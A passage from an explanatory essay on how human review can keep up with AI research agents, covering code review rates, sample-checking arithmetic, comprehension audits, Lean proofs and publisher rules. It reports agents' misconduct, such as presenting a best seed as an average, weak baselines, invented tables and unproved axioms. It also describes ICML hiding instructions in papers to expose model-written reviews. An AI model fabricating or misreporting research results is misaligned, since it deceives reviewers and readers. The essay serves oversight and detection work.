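People commented on more pull requests than before, but the number with no human review rose about ninefold. The cause seems to be the growing volume of pull requests rather than a relaxed attitude to AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review. The labelled ones also received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first review.

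The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, but the reduced review could still have done harm, because developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss many defects. In research, an error such as the dropped students could go unnoticed for years because no customer would complain.

Human review can also become less thorough without becoming less frequent. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, analysed open-source projects from 224 organisations. For pull requests with no sign of AI use, the share that received a formal human review stayed at around 80% from early 2024 to mid-2026. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of the earlier rate, and to 36% for pull requests with signs of AI use. Longer changes may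 contain more routine code that needs no comment, so attention may have fallen less than the comment rate.

Review is far less common in other projects. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79.0% of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. Bodkin and colleagues chose projects from prominent AI developers and large organisations, which probably have more reviewers available.

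According to *Research acceleration* (2026), by mid-August OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours per person per day if spread evenly. Agents may spend much of this time waiting for programs to finish, so reviewing it wouldn't take a person 25 hours, but nobody could follow all of it and still do other work.

OpenAI also reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This shows that people still contribute to much of the agents' success, but not how many errors they caught, since an intervention could be a correction, a clarification or a change of mind. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the measure doesn't distinguish someone who understood the code from someone who only saw that the output looked wrong.

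Peer reviewers are also handing work to language models. Library Learning Space (2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because an author had broken its rules on using language models to review other papers. The organisers hid instructions in the papers they sent out, which prompted a model to put telltale signs in its review. A reviewer who noticed and removed the signs would not have been caught, so the number of violations is probably higher.

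### What 22 random checks can show

If people can't check everything, they can check a random sample. Suppose a share p of a paper's claims are wrong and a reviewer checks n of them at random. The chance of finding at least one error is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 22 of them has about a 90% chance of finding at least one error. The chance of finding no error is 90% for each check, and 0.9²², or about 10%, for all 22. Bodkin and colleagues calculated the number of checks needed at other error rates. Their table is for audits of research teams, but the same arithmetic applies to claims.

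| Share that is wrong | Checks for a 50% chance | Checks for a 90% chance | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The number of checks needed depends very little on the length of the paper, so sampling saves the most work on long papers. However, sampling is poor at finding rare errors. If only 1% of claims are wrong, a reviewer who checks 22 claims has a 20% chance of finding an error, and would need to check 230 for a 90% chance.

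Checking a sample of claims can show that a paper is unreliable, but it doesn't correct the errors outside the sample. The agents' papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed had about 147 numerical claims each. If 15 of those were wrong, a reviewer who sampled 22 claims would find two or three of the errors on average and miss the rest. A reviewer who finds one error should therefore send the whole paper back instead of correcting that number and accepting the others.

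The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error in the claims they check. If they notice only half, a 10% error rate looks like 5%, and they need 45 checks instead of 22. The reviewer, not the agent, must choose the sample, and should draw it from the whole paper. If all the errors are in one invented table, 22 checks in another table will find none. The reviewer should also check every claim in the abstract, because a random sample can easily miss the number readers will remember.

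Checking even a sample of the numbers takes a lot of time at the rate agents write. If tracing one number takes ten minutes, 22 checks take almost four hours. Making 22 checks in each of the 936 studies in the alphaXiv trial would take one person about 86 forty-hour weeks.

### Testing whether people understand the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose spot-checking people's understanding as well as the work itself. In a comprehension audit, independent experts pick a piece of research at an AI company and question the people responsible, as in an oral examination, without letting them use AI to produce their answers. At least one of them must be able to explain each important part of the design, code and process, though they needn't explain why a neural network behaves as it does. If they fail, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they understand it.

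The proposal responds to a real risk that people who delegate more work to agents become less able to check it. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI became worse at understanding concepts, reading code and debugging, which are skills a reviewer needs. Bodkin and colleagues also cite an older experiment in which people verified more when they felt accountable for a decision, so the prospect of an audit might improve checking even of work that the auditors never select.

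No company has tried comprehension audits, and passing one would not prove that the research is right. The person in charge of the tutoring study could explain the merge command well and still not know that it had dropped 140 students. A good examiner might expose the mistake by asking how many students were in the final table.

### When software can check a proof

In mathematics, a person can sometimes skip reading most of an agent's work. A proof assistant such as Lean checks a proof written in a formal language and accepts it only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and results it has already checked. Ding and colleagues call such programs sound, deterministic verifiers, in contrast to a language model that gives its opinion of a proof. The result of the check doesn't depend on how many times the agent failed before or how confidently it wrote.

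A person still has to check that the formal statement means what the paper claims. In Lean, for example, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives zero, so an agent can prove that a − b is never negative for natural numbers a and b. The proof is valid, but a reader who assumes ordinary subtraction would think the statement is false, since 3 − 5 is negative. An agent could also add an unproved assumption as an axiom, though Lean can list the axioms that a proof uses. Checking the statement and the axioms usually takes much less time than reading the proof, which may run to thousands of lines.

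In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with formal proofs in Lean, and OpenAI said that the results without them could contain errors. A mathematician checking a manuscript with a formal proof can concentrate on the statement, the definitions and whether the result is new or interesting, but without one, someone has to follow the whole argument.

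In empirical research, no program can prove that an agent chose a fair baseline or that a dataset represents real patients. Some fields can partly check an agent's work by running a test outside the model. Ding and colleagues give the example of FunSearch, which made advances in mathematics by having a language model propose programs and keeping only those that scored well when a separate program ran them. Physical experiments can also serve as tests, but their reliability depends on the measurement. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, was reported to have made dozens of new inorganic compounds, but other scientists later questioned how they had been identified.

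### What conferences, archives and journals require

arXiv has one of the strictest penalties, a one-year ban for authors who submit a paper with "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Hallucinated references count as evidence, as do comments the model left in the text, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers. According to the policy statement quoted in FlowingData (2026), such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper".

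That inference goes too far for a paper with one false reference out of 40, but it has some support. The manuscripts that moderators rejected had a much higher rate of false references than the ones they accepted, so false references tend to accompany other problems.

Under the statement, authors must also get later papers through peer review before posting them on arXiv. In July 2026, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026) that this requirement applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three papers. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and readers' complaints. It typically holds all co-authors responsible. Sigurðsson says that detection tools soon go out of date as models change and authors adapt. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content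 ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

ICLR 2026 allowed authors to use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the output. It said it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed use without review. ICLR (2026) describes a more careful procedure for false references, in which the program chairs checked every flagged reference by hand and at least three people looked at each affected paper. The chairs rejected every paper with a confirmed hallucinated reference and let authors appeal. People are essential at this step because Sakai and colleagues found that most of the papers software flags are false alarms.

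Rock-Torcivia reports that Springer Nature, *Science* and other major publishers don't allow AI tools as authors, and that most journals require authors to declare AI use. Most publishers hold authors fully responsible for accuracy, but journals rely mainly on authors to certify that they have followed the rules. *Science* treats undisclosed AI use as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation by the author's institution, retraction and a ban.

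These rules work best on errors that leave a visible trace in the text. If an agent reports the result from its best seed as an average, or tests against an untrained baseline, neither a reference checker nor a search for stray model comments would find the error. Responsibility rules apply to such errors only after someone has discovered them.

### Who should do the checking

Nihar Shah, whose team tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory, wants research agents to log what they tried, what failed and what they reported, and wants people to stay involved. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* quotes him as saying it took "a lot of sleuthing to track down" the agents' misconduct. His team's study provides good evidence for keeping logs, since its judge model did little better than guess without the logs and code. But that experiment tested a language model, not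 people, and someone has to find time to read the logs. Requiring human oversight won't achieve much if the overseer approves the work without comment, as reviewers at He and colleagues' company increasingly did.

Samuel Schmidgall, who helped develop Agent Laboratory, says that current systems already come with disclaimers that humans need to oversee every stage. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, says that he and his colleagues don't advocate publishing the output as it is. The evidence on references suggests that such warnings, though reasonable, are a weak safeguard. Model developers also tell users to verify output, yet hallucinated references still get into the literature. Researchers under pressure to publish may similarly skip checks on an agent's work.

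A third view is that the check must be outside the agent's control but needn't be human. Ding and colleagues rank human judgement in the bottom band of verification signals, well below formal proofs and executable tests. Several results support them. Atinafu and Cohen's clean scoring code worked without anyone reading what the agents had written. Bianchi and colleagues' checker found hundreds of real mistakes that had already passed human peer review. Authors also miss errors in their own work. Qazinform reported that in a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026, 35% said a Google checking tool had found errors in their manuscripts.

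Bodkin and colleagues object that AI review can't replace human understanding because nobody has shown it to be adequate. Their objection is strongest when the checker is another language model, which may share the agent's blind spots. It has less force against a proof assistant or a fixed script that compares a paper with its files, since people can inspect how those programs work and measure how often they fail.

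Software also can't decide whether a question is worth asking or what would count as a fair test. The experts in the shadow evaluations were well placed to judge this because they had spent months on the same questions. Few reviewers have that advantage, so the value of a human signature on an agent's paper depends on how much the reviewer knew and how much time they spent on it.
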